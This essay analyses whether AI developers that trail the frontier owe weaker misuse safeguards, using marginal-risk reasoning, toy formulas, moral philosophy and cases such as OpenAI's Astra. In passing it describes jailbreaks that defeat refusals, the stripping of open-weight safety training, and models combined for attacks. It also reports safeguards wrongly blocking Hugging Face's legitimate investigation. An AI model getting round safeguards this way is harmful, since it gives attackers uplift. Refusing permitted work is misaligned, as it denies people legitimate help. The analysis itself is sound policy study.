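# Should AI developers behind the frontier owe weaker safeguards?

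## What it means to tie a safeguard duty to the frontier

General-purpose AI models can write text, program computers and answer questions on almost any subject, and people could use some of these abilities to cause harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or checking who its users are. How strict these safeguards should be is an open question even for the most capable models. A further question is whether a developer may use weaker safeguards than the leading company if its own model can do only what other available models already do, and so seems to add little risk.

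In a hypothetical case, a company called Leader finishes a model in January that can guide a person with little training through breaking into a hospital's computer network, which no earlier model could do. Leader trains the model to refuse such requests, uses a second program to screen users' messages and the model's answers, vets customers who want the model for security work, and watches for abuse. In June, another company, Follower, finishes a model that can do the same thing and nothing more dangerous. What safeguards does Follower owe?

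The frontier is the highest level of capability that any existing model has reached, overall or in one domain. A leader is a developer whose model sets the frontier, and a follower is one whose best model only matches what others already offer. A follower's capability lag is the time it takes to match a given level, which is five months here. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the frontier moves as models improve. By June, Leader may well have something stronger on sale. The case is hard because Follower can then be behind the frontier and above the dangerous level at the same time.

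Rank also depends on the domain. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within a day, it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding, which is programming what users see, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A week later, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* judged it far worse than the top models at finding security flaws. Moonshot would therefore be a follower on the hospital question.

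Under a fixed-threshold duty, any model above a set capability level needs the safeguards, whatever other developers have released, so Follower owes the same safeguards in June that Leader owed in January. The strictness of a capability-relative duty depends on how a model compares with other developers' models, so Follower may owe weaker safeguards because Leader reached that capability level first.

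In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explicitly propose matching the safety work on a release to its distance from the best closed models, meaning those that run only on their developers' own systems. A release that surpasses those models warrants the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standard evaluations and shared safety guidance. One well below them needs only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and its community of users. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that would benefit from the lighter treatment whenever its models trail. Tse and colleagues would also suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, for instance in cyber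 offence or biology, with no stated exception for models that trail.

### Safeguards, risks and baselines

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as Leader's screening program. "Risk" can mean two different quantities, and they can give opposite impressions of the same company.

Suppose attackers use AI to break into eleven hospital networks a year, six with Leader's model and five with Follower's. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from one model or from all models together. Here it is five break-ins a year for Follower's model and eleven for both models. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. If Follower had released nothing, four of its five attackers would have succeeded with Leader's model instead, leaving ten break-ins. Follower's marginal risk is therefore one break-in a year, although attackers used its model in five.

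The baseline is the state of the world against which a model's marginal risk is measured. The figure of one comes from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI models, or includes only those available at a fixed past date, such as 2023. Without Leader's model, perhaps ten of the eleven attackers would have used Follower's, so the same model would have a marginal risk of ten.

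The baseline for measuring marginal risk varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes existing models in its definition of marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists developers' baselines that range from human performance to a company's own previous model.

The main reason to use marginal risk, despite its sensitivity to the choice of baseline, is that absolute risk is so hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating the total risk. It is sometimes possible to tell that a model increases risk without knowing how high the risk was before. The hospital example gives numbers that nobody has for real models.

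The example also relies on an unstated assumption that four of Follower's attackers would have succeeded with Leader's model instead, which is why Follower's marginal risk was only one break-in. If Leader's safeguards had stopped those four, Follower would have added five break-ins. It therefore matters a great deal whether a capability merely exists or has reached unguarded availability, the state in which a person with harmful aims can obtain it without meeting effective safeguards. Leader's release in January did not create that state if its refusals and screening work, but a stolen copy of the model might.

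The surest way to create it is an open-weight release. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and nobody can recall them. In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares such a model to a helper you take home and use however you want.

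A downloaded model keeps its safety training, but that training is easy to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Ordinary users don't need to do this themselves, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result. The developer's user vetting and monitoring don't carry over to downloaded copies. If Follower plans to publish its weights, it therefore has to do most of what it can about misuse beforehand. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

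### Three reasons for asking less of Follower

People who think Follower should owe less than Leader may have different reasons. These are easy to confuse, because a company behind the frontier is often small and often has a weak model.

Follower's model may be too weak to be dangerous. If it could not help anyone break into a hospital, it would not need safeguards against hospital break-ins, and hardly anybody disputes this. Fixed-threshold duties already allow for this, since they don't apply to models below the threshold. In July 2026 Semafor's columnist took this view of Chinese open-weight models, writing that they could not yet do much damage but could in the future.

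Being well below the frontier doesn't always make a model harmless. It may do so while the frontier itself is only just dangerous, but once the frontier has moved well past the dangerous level, a model can trail it by a wide margin and still be dangerous.

Follower may instead be small or poor. Screening programs and vetting staff cost money, and a start-up with forty employees will feel the expense more than a giant will. That is a reasonable argument for sparing small firms paperwork, but a much weaker one for tolerating more danger. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors that they cannot consider a firm's size or financial position when judging whether it has reduced its risks far enough. Its stated reason is to keep a level playing field. A company behind the frontier also need not be poor, since Follower could be a rich company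 that started late.

Or the capability may already exist elsewhere. In this case, Follower's model is dangerous and Follower can afford the safeguards, but they would achieve little because an attacker can get the same help from another source. The premise, as Tse and colleagues state it, is that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

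Changing one fact shows which reason somebody is relying on. If Follower had a billion dollars, it could no longer argue that it can't afford stronger safeguards. If every rival model were taken off the market, the argument from existing capability would fail too, but a model too weak to break into anything would still be harmless. Only the argument from existing capability makes Follower's duty depend on what other developers have done, and the dispute over developers behind the frontier concerns just that argument.

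### What kind of duty

"Duty" can mean a company's own commitment, a legal requirement or a moral obligation, and Follower may owe different things under each. Commitments are the most common kind for now. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. A company can rewrite its own commitments, and several large developers have reserved the right to relax theirs if a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

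This argument makes some sense for a single company. Follower cannot control what Leader or a third developer does, so it has to take their safeguards as given. But a legislature can bind both Leader and Follower, so it is partly responsible when another developer offers the capability unguarded, though it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded or bind every developer abroad. An argument that excuses Follower from adopting stronger safeguards alone may therefore not justify exempting followers by law.

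Anthropic's safety policy draws a similar line. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the policy now separates what the company will do on its own from what it wants everyone to be required to do. He criticizes this because he thinks a company should try very hard to meet at least the standard it wants imposed on others.

The moral question is which of the hospital numbers Follower should answer for. If Follower is answerable only for the difference it makes to the world, the number is one. If a supplier is answerable for the harm it helps its customers do, the number is five, even though four of those customers would have found another supplier. Both views have serious defenders in ordinary ethics, outside AI, and measuring models will not settle which is right.

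British safety law has a useful test called reasonable practicability. A firm must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

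For Follower, the result of the test depends on how much risk its screening program would remove. If the program would prevent five break-ins a year, the company needs a very good excuse for doing without it. If it would prevent only one, because the other four attackers would succeed elsewhere, the excuse can be weaker, though a break-in at one hospital is still much more serious than bruised knees. HSE also warns that a high standard at a few firms does not automatically bind the rest, so Follower does not owe the same safeguards as Leader just because Leader has them, and that a practice shared by the whole industry may still be too lax.

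### Wasted safeguards and short leads

Two considerations conflict here. The first is that redundant safeguards are wasteful. Suppose a third company has already published an open-weight model that is as good as Follower's at breaking into hospitals and as easy to use. An attacker who knows of it loses nothing when Follower's model refuses to help. Follower still pays for the screening, which can also get in the way of honest customers. For example, CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it. The investigators turned to open-weight models instead. Williams and colleagues criticize relaxing safeguards to match a rival, but they grant that it seems reasonable on its face to ask why a company should spend time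 and money on measures that don't make the world appreciably safer.

Followers also do not stay behind for long. Kimi K3's quick rise on one coding leaderboard is weak evidence by itself, but it shows how a company can trail in general and still catch up quickly in a particular skill. If Follower takes five months to match what Leader could do in January, and owes little in the way of safeguards because it comes second, then Leader's safeguards keep the capability from hospital attackers for only those five months, after which the attackers use Follower's model. Leader and the next developer to catch up can then both argue that Follower's weak safeguards make their own redundant. Each step may add very little risk compared with the one before, but as Tse and colleagues warn, small increases across successive releases can compound into a large one.

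## The marginal-risk argument for lighter duties

The argument that excuses Follower because attackers can get the same help elsewhere has five premises:

1. Developers owe safeguards because, and only so far as, safeguards reduce expected harm.
2. Blocking a capability reduces expected harm very little if people can get it just as easily elsewhere.
3. People can get Follower's dangerous capabilities just as easily elsewhere.
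4. Safeguards cost money and time, and they make a model less useful.
5. A developer owes a safeguard only if the reduction in harm is worth the cost.

If all five are true, Follower does not owe the safeguards that Leader owed in January. This conclusion applies only to capabilities that attackers can get elsewhere. If Follower's model were also the first that could help someone shut down a water plant, Follower would owe full safeguards against that use.

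None of the argument's premises is about the frontier. Being behind it is only evidence that a capability is available elsewhere, and poor evidence if the only comparable model is well guarded. But once somebody publishes an unguarded model that is just as good, the argument supports lighter duties for Leader as much as for Follower. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore want duties to depend on what attackers can get, since a company's rank is at best a rough guide to that.

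### Where the method comes from

The method of judging a model by the risk it adds grew out of a dispute about open-weight models. Critics warned that published weights would help people build bioweapons, run scams and break into computers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites them for the concept of marginal risk, which it calls central to many analyses.

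Kapoor and colleagues adapted a six-step procedure from computer security. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. She then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. After that, she looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and records her uncertainties and assumptions.

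Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two threats. The first was the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low here, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The second threat was fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women. But users could tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and people without any expertise could then use the tuned version on an ordinary laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable. The words "just as easily" in premise 2 are therefore important, because a capability can exist for years before it is easy to use.

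The February 2024 judgement that marginal risk is low for software flaws depends on two assumptions: that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both need rechecking as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these six studies are insufficient to show an added risk, not that the studies are wrong or that open models are safe. Follower needs evidence that the added risk is small, and missing evidence of added risk does not provide it. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their procedure is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it does not weigh benefits against risks, misses dangers that nobody has thought of, and does not get developers to coordinate. Concluding that a developer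 owes less because its model adds little risk also requires premises 1 and 5, which are moral.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by international experts, describes a high-level consensus that people should evaluate the risks of openness as marginal risks, because an intervention should be no heavier than the risk warrants. But it adds that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk they will tolerate and keep that level stable, so that small increases cannot compound unnoticed. Fifteen successive increases of 5%, for example, would more than double the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether some open-weight models should be subject to special requirements or exemptions.

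Follower also has to show that its model's capabilities are available elsewhere. Researchers can test this with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and another uses other tools. The 2025 report cites early studies in which people with only the internet found bioweapon-related information roughly as often as people who also had a 2023 chatbot. That comparison would not help Follower much. Follower would need to give the second group the unguarded model that supposedly makes its own safeguards pointless, and see whether they do as well as people using Follower's model.

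Such evidence is scarce. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is unclear how much counterfactual risk (risk that would not exist without the models) open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

### The easiest-source model

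A simple formula shows when the argument works. Suppose an attacker looks over all the available AI models and picks whichever gives the most help. Each model *i* has a capability *c*ᵢ for the harmful task, from 0 to 10, and safeguards of effectiveness *s*ᵢ, from 0 to 1. Effectiveness is the share of the help that the safeguards take away, so the attacker gets *c*ᵢ × (1 − *s*ᵢ) from that model. The risk depends only on the best source:

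risk = *k* × the largest value of *c*ᵢ × (1 − *s*ᵢ) over all models

The constant *k* converts help into expected harm, and setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real models.

Suppose Leader's and Follower's models both have a capability of 8, and Leader's safeguards have an effectiveness of 0.9. Attackers can then get a capability of 0.8 from Leader's model. Follower can either match those safeguards or use none.

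| What attackers can get besides Follower's model | Risk if Follower matches Leader's safeguards | Risk if Follower uses none |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's guarded model only | 0.8 | 8 |
| Leader's model and an unguarded model of capability 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Leader's model and an unguarded model of capability 8 | 8 | 8 |

Follower is equally far behind the frontier in both rows, but its safeguards reduce risk only in the top one. In the bottom row, attackers who meet a refusal switch to the unguarded model and get just as much help, so the marginal-risk argument holds fully. In the top row, the same capability exists elsewhere only behind good safeguards, so a careless release by Follower multiplies the risk by ten.

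The middle row, where an unguarded alternative exists but is somewhat worse, is probably the more common situation. Let *m* be the most help that attackers can get from anyone else, and *c* the capability of Follower's model. Follower's safeguards reduce the risk until its model offers attackers no more than *m*, which happens at an effectiveness of 1 − *m*/*c*. Stronger safeguards achieve nothing more. With *m* at 5 and *c* at 8, the threshold is 0.375, so Follower could accept the whole argument and still owe safeguards that remove more than a third of the help its model would give, if it can afford them. It owes none only when the unguarded alternative is at least as good as its own model.

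The alternative could also be a closed model with weak safeguards. Suppose attackers learn to bypass most of the refusals of Leader's model, reducing the effectiveness of its safeguards to 0.25. Leader's model then offers them 6, and Follower's safeguards are useful only up to the same 0.25. Relatedly, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without examining how well its safeguards work.

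The formula also shows a problem with how Tse and colleagues apply marginal risk. They base the level of scrutiny on how far a release is behind the best closed models, which may be well guarded, rather than on what attackers can get elsewhere. Suppose the best closed model has a capability of 10 and safeguards of effectiveness 0.9, so its risk is 1. A new open-weight model has a capability of only 6, well below the frontier, but attackers can remove its safeguards completely. If no other available model gives attackers more than 1, this release raises the risk from 1 to 6, yet it warrants only lighter measures under their scheme. Their other rules might catch it, since they also set red lines and hold that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability than a closed one. It would still be better to compare a release with what attackers can already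 get without safeguards.

The formula simplifies by assuming that attackers know every source and can switch between them without difficulty, and that a second unguarded model adds nothing to the harm done with the first. Real attackers may not behave this way, and where they don't, Follower's safeguards prevent more harm than the table shows.

### How the costs enter

A safeguard that doesn't reduce risk isn't worth any burden, even under the British test of reasonable practicability. If it does reduce risk, the reduction has to be measured in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Follower may add only a small percentage to the risk of hospital break-ins, but if break-ins are common, that increase could affect many patients.

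The cost of reducing a risk doesn't always matter, either. Koessler and colleagues describe an approach used in other industries that sets two limits on risk. Between the limits, the test of reasonable practicability applies. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, so premise 5 does not hold.

Whether the limit restricts Follower depends on which harm it covers. If it covers the harm that people do with Follower's own model, Follower has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market, even if attackers would switch to another model. If it covers the total harm from all models, Follower may be unable to bring that total below the limit.

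### Does it matter that someone else would supply it?

Suppose the unguarded model in the bottom row of the table comes from a company called Publisher, and Follower also releases its model without safeguards. Follower can truthfully say that adding safeguards would change nothing, because people could still use Publisher's model. Publisher could truthfully say the same about Follower's. But if both had used safeguards as good as Leader's, the risk would have been 0.8 instead of 8, so together they account for nine-tenths of it.

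An arms dealer makes the same excuse when he says that his customer would have gone to a competitor. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* and observed that most people are unlikely to take it very seriously in particular cases. Yet the excuse is very hard to fault if moral decisions should rest mainly or wholly on their consequences.

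Glover treats it as one of several arguments that one person's actions are insignificant. His best-known example concerns another of these arguments, that a single contribution is too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit took one villager's bowl, each would plainly have harmed somebody. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. The villagers still go hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, which equals one villager's lunch.

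This is a good answer to a developer who says its release makes things only slightly worse. It does not answer Follower, who says its release makes things no worse. The villagers are just as hungry if one bandit stays at home and another eats his share.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses overdetermined harm, which is harm with more than one sufficient cause. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the man died, but it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

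Follower and Publisher resemble the two shooters because together they could have kept the capability from attackers. But the shooters kill the man themselves, while the companies supply a tool that someone else chooses to misuse. Under Parfit's test, the attackers could also have prevented the harm on their own. His example still shows that "it would have happened anyway" is not a complete defence. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they ask whether harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act.

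A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can accept all this about the two companies and still defend Follower. Follower has to decide what to do now that Publisher's weights are out and nobody can recall them, and its safeguards would not save any hospitals. Parfit's own treatment of rescues supports this reply. In one of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person will take your place if you leave, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. Parfit thinks you should save the ten, even though your share of the miners' rescue might seem to be twenty-five lives.

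The same reasoning counts against holding Follower responsible for all five hospital break-ins when four would have happened without it. It also suggests that Follower should spend its safety budget where the money would prevent harm, such as on helping hospitals fix their software. A company that skips the safeguards and keeps the money cannot use this defence, because the person who leaves the platform is justified only because he goes on to save ten people.

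Consequentialists also have reasons to distrust the excuse, one of which is uncertainty. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses cases in which many people's acts together have bad results although no single act seems to matter. For example, a shopper who buys one chicken probably doesn't change how many the butcher orders. But if the butcher orders another 25 after every 25 sales, each shopper has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of each purchase is therefore one more chicken ordered.

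Follower is in a similar position if it is not quite sure about Publisher's model. Suppose Follower thinks there is an 80% chance that Publisher's model is as useful to attackers as its own, and a 20% chance that it is useless to them. If Follower uses no safeguards, the risk is 8 either way. If it matches Leader's safeguards, there is an 80% chance that the risk is 8 and a 20% chance that it is 0.8, for an average of 6.56. The safeguards would probably achieve nothing, but they still reduce the expected risk by 18%. For a harm as serious as attacks on hospitals, that could justify a lot of spending.

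A follower's choice may also influence other developers. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A follower that refuses to act recklessly at least gives the next company one less excuse. Glover thought that acts of moral independence help weaken social pressures, and a consequentialist has to count effects like these.

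People are also bad at judging their own excuses. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover's essay, describes the worry that people would rationalize terrible behaviour by arguing badly that their actions make no difference. One solution in the notes is to keep the idea secret from most people, but this will not work for AI safeguards because a legislature cannot pass a secret exemption. Every developer also has a commercial reason to believe that its own model is replaceable.

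Non-consequentialists can reject premise 1. They may hold that supplying a hospital attacker is wrong in itself, even if someone else would have done it. Or they may think it unfair that Leader pays for safeguards while Follower saves the money and competes for the same customers. According to the class notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), someone who worries about fairness thinks unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anybody. Such a person can still object even if Follower's safeguards would prevent no break-ins.

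The strength of the excuse probably depends on the safeguard. It is weakest when Follower knows who the attacker is. If a customer's messages show that he plans to break into a hospital, closing his account costs almost nothing, and Follower would knowingly be helping him if it left the account open, even though he could download Publisher's model instead. The excuse is much better for an expensive program that screens every customer to catch a few unknown attackers. The program's whole purpose is to prevent break-ins, and it prevents none if those attackers then get the same help from Publisher.

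## When another model makes a safeguard redundant

The case for excusing Follower depends heavily on its third premise, that people can get the dangerous capability just as easily elsewhere. In June, the only other model that can guide a beginner through a hospital break-in is Leader's. Anybody can open an account with Leader, but its safeguards leave an attacker with far less help than the model is capable of giving.

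Suppose Leader's safeguards are 95% effective and Follower's are 50% effective, and both models have a capability of 8. In the easiest-source model, the risk depends only on whichever model gives attackers the most help. Leader's model gives them 0.4 and Follower's gives them 4. Follower's release therefore creates the main route to harm and multiplies the risk by ten, even though its model can do nothing new and its safeguards remove half of the help.

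Leader can then do very little to reduce the risk. If it improved its safeguards from 95% to 99%, the risk would still be 4, because attackers would still go to Follower. If Follower improved its own from 50% to 75%, the risk would fall to 2. A rule that required less of Follower because it came second would relax safeguards at the one company where better ones would help.

Follower's model could also be clearly worse than Leader's and still have this effect. With a capability of 5 and the same 50% safeguards, it would offer attackers 2.5, about six times what they can get from Leader. At some point a weaker model becomes useless for attacking a hospital, but the formula doesn't show where, because in the formula help shrinks smoothly as capability falls.

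### On sale but guarded

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is on general sale, but its most dangerous functions are not. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and the first to reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can, without human direction, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks that use them.

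OpenAI promised Astra to ordinary subscribers within days, but Fortune (2026) reported that their version would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks". The most advanced cyber features would go to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that approved defenders would get access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

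A follower with an equally skilled model would have been wrong to treat its own refusals as redundant that September, even though it could truthfully have told a regulator that anyone with a subscription could use a model this capable. If it had dropped those refusals, and no other such model was circulating without safeguards, it would have been the first company to give the public that capability.

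OpenAI measured a gap of this kind in its previous generation of models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test made up of requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the generally available model, completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on Sol and offered only to approved users, completed 95.0%.

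Some of that difference could come from the extra security training that GPT-5.6-Cyber received. I doubt that much of it does, 

because Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on two of OpenAI's own tests of skill. Most of the gap probably comes from what each model refuses. Taking away the screening programs for approved users raised Sol's figure only to 2.0%, so Sol's own refusals must account for nearly all of the low score. The sample requests that OpenAI published are blunt ones, though, and the test doesn't show what an attacker could get by disguising his aims.

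The vetting is also a safeguard. To use either Daybreak tier, people have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal attestations. Since September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. This matters because an attacker who took over an approved account would have a much less guarded model.

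Published test scores may not describe the version of a model that the public can use. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI notes that its results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. A follower that matched the score and cited Astra as the existing alternative would be citing a version the public cannot get.

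OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised successor in November 2026. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used the new model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI is offering the model first to selected security partners and trusted defenders. It may well advance the frontier in cyber offence, but an attacker without an approved account gains nothing from it unless he gets access by theft or deception.

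### Guards that fail and get repaired

Models with safeguards still answer some of the requests they are meant to refuse. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would get past Astra's refusals at least once about half the time.

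This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. One person's attempts are not independent, and attackers may lose their accounts before the eighth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also explains that its jailbreak tests try the model without the classifiers that check conversations in the public product. But the calculation does show that a refusal rate differs from effectiveness in the easiest-source model, where effectiveness means the share of help that all the safeguards together take away from a persistent attacker. Nobody can infer the 95% in Leader's case from refusal rates, and a rival's safeguards are even harder to verify.

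The developer of a closed model can also fix its safeguards after release. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks.

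A safeguard can be redundant for only a short time. Suppose someone discovers a jailbreak that makes Leader's safeguards useless, and Follower publishes its weights because attackers can already get the same help from Leader. Three weeks later, Leader fixes the problem. Follower's reason for publishing no longer holds, but its weights are still available. A temporary weakness in one closed model might justify a temporary change to another, but it's a bad reason to publish weights, because that can't be undone.

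### Whether attackers would switch

Now suppose Publisher has released an open-weight model as good as Follower's at hospital break-ins, and somebody has removed its refusals and posted the modified version. The capability is now available without safeguards. Under the easiest-source model, Follower's safeguards therefore have no value, but only because the easiest-source model makes simplifying assumptions about attackers.

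Williams and colleagues of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examine these assumptions by asking what would have to be true for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to those of an equally capable rival. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, switching to it would have to be easy, and using both models would have to give attackers no advantage over using one. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They do not base these judgements on measurements of how attackers behave.

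**Awareness** can fail because a model's dangerous abilities are not always public knowledge. An attacker may also use a famous model because he has never heard of a more capable one. If Follower makes a popular chatbot and Publisher is known mainly to programmers, Follower's refusals will stop some people who would not have found Publisher's model. This protection probably weakens with time, since many attackers could learn of the best unguarded model from a single widely read post.

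**Switching costs** are probably low in most cases, as Williams and colleagues accept. Moving from a closed model to an open one can be harder because the user may need powerful hardware and some skill to set the model up. Renting access from a hosting company avoids much of this trouble, though the host may add its own safeguards. Habit matters too. Someone who uses Follower's model every day at work and has a grudge against the local hospital might ask it for help on impulse, but not spend a weekend installing another model if it refuses.

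A simple calculation shows how much these frictions are worth. Suppose 100 people try to use Follower's model for break-ins, its safeguards would stop 90% of them, and 30% would not switch to another model if stopped:

- Of the 30 who would not switch, the safeguards stop 27, and those attempts end there.
- Of the 70 who would switch, the safeguards stop 63, who all get the same help from Publisher's model.
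- The remaining 10 get past Follower's safeguards.

The safeguards therefore prevent 27 of the 100 attempts. In general, the share of attempts prevented equals the share of attackers who would not switch models multiplied by the share the safeguards stop. In the hospital case, four of Follower's five attackers would have succeeded elsewhere, so the same safeguards would prevent an average of 0.9 break-ins a year.

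That is less than a third of what the safeguards would achieve if Publisher's model did not exist, so each prevented attempt costs Follower more than three times as much. Under the British test of reasonable practicability, this could excuse Follower from a safeguard whose cost was already close to grossly disproportionate, but not from a cheap one.

The 30% is invented, and the result depends on it. It is also a share of attempts, and some attempts do far more harm than others. The people who give up after one refusal are likely to be amateurs, while an organised criminal gang will compare models. If each of the 70 switchers would do ten times as much damage as each of the 30 others, the safeguards would still prevent 27% of attempts but less than 4% of the damage. Publisher's model may therefore make Follower's safeguards almost useless against a harm that only experts can cause. The safeguards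 are more useful where AI lets beginners do serious damage, which is the danger in the hospital case.

**Complementarity** means that two models are more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues warn that models with slightly different strengths could enable worse harm together than any one of them could alone, citing Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024).

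Suppose a hospital break-in has two steps, tricking an employee into giving up a password and then taking control of the network. Publisher's model scores 8 on the first step and 2 on the second, and Follower's scores 2 and 8. An attack is only as strong as its weaker step, so an attacker has a capability of 2 with either model alone and 8 with both. The two models have the same average score, so comparing averages would suggest that Follower's adds nothing, even though its release quadruples what attackers can do. Follower can treat its safeguard as redundant only if Publisher's model already covers every step on which Follower's would help.

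### Harm without an attacker

The cases discussed so far involve people who want to cause harm and will look elsewhere when a model refuses, but plenty of harm from AI is unintended. A model may give dangerous medical advice to a patient who wants to get better, or encourage a delusion in someone who only wanted company. Williams and colleagues point out that such accidents are likely to increase with the number of people exposed to a risky model.

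Suppose Publisher's chatbot has ten million users and its bad medical advice seriously harms one in every 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. Follower's chatbot has five million users. Without safeguards, it would harm people at the same rate, or 50 a year, and with good safeguards it would harm five. Follower's safeguards therefore prevent 45 injuries a year, and Publisher's record doesn't change that number, because patients who get good advice don't go looking for worse advice.

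Marginal risk, as developers usually define it, compares a release with no release, but a duty to add safeguards depends on the difference in harm between a guarded release and an unguarded one. Suppose, in this example, that all of Follower's users would have used Publisher's chatbot if Follower had released nothing. Fifty of them would then have come to harm anyway, so the marginal risk of releasing Follower's chatbot without safeguards is zero. The safeguards would still prevent 45 injuries. Both differences are zero when every attacker switches to another model, but they are unequal here because the people at risk would keep using Follower's chatbot whether or not it had safeguards.

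Some of Astra's safeguards are protective in this way. OpenAI trains the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with users the company believes are under 18, and to encourage teenagers who seem to need help to contact parents, counsellors or other people they trust. Some teenagers will look for a chatbot with fewer limits, and the earlier reasoning about switching applies to them, but most of the benefit goes to those who don't. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

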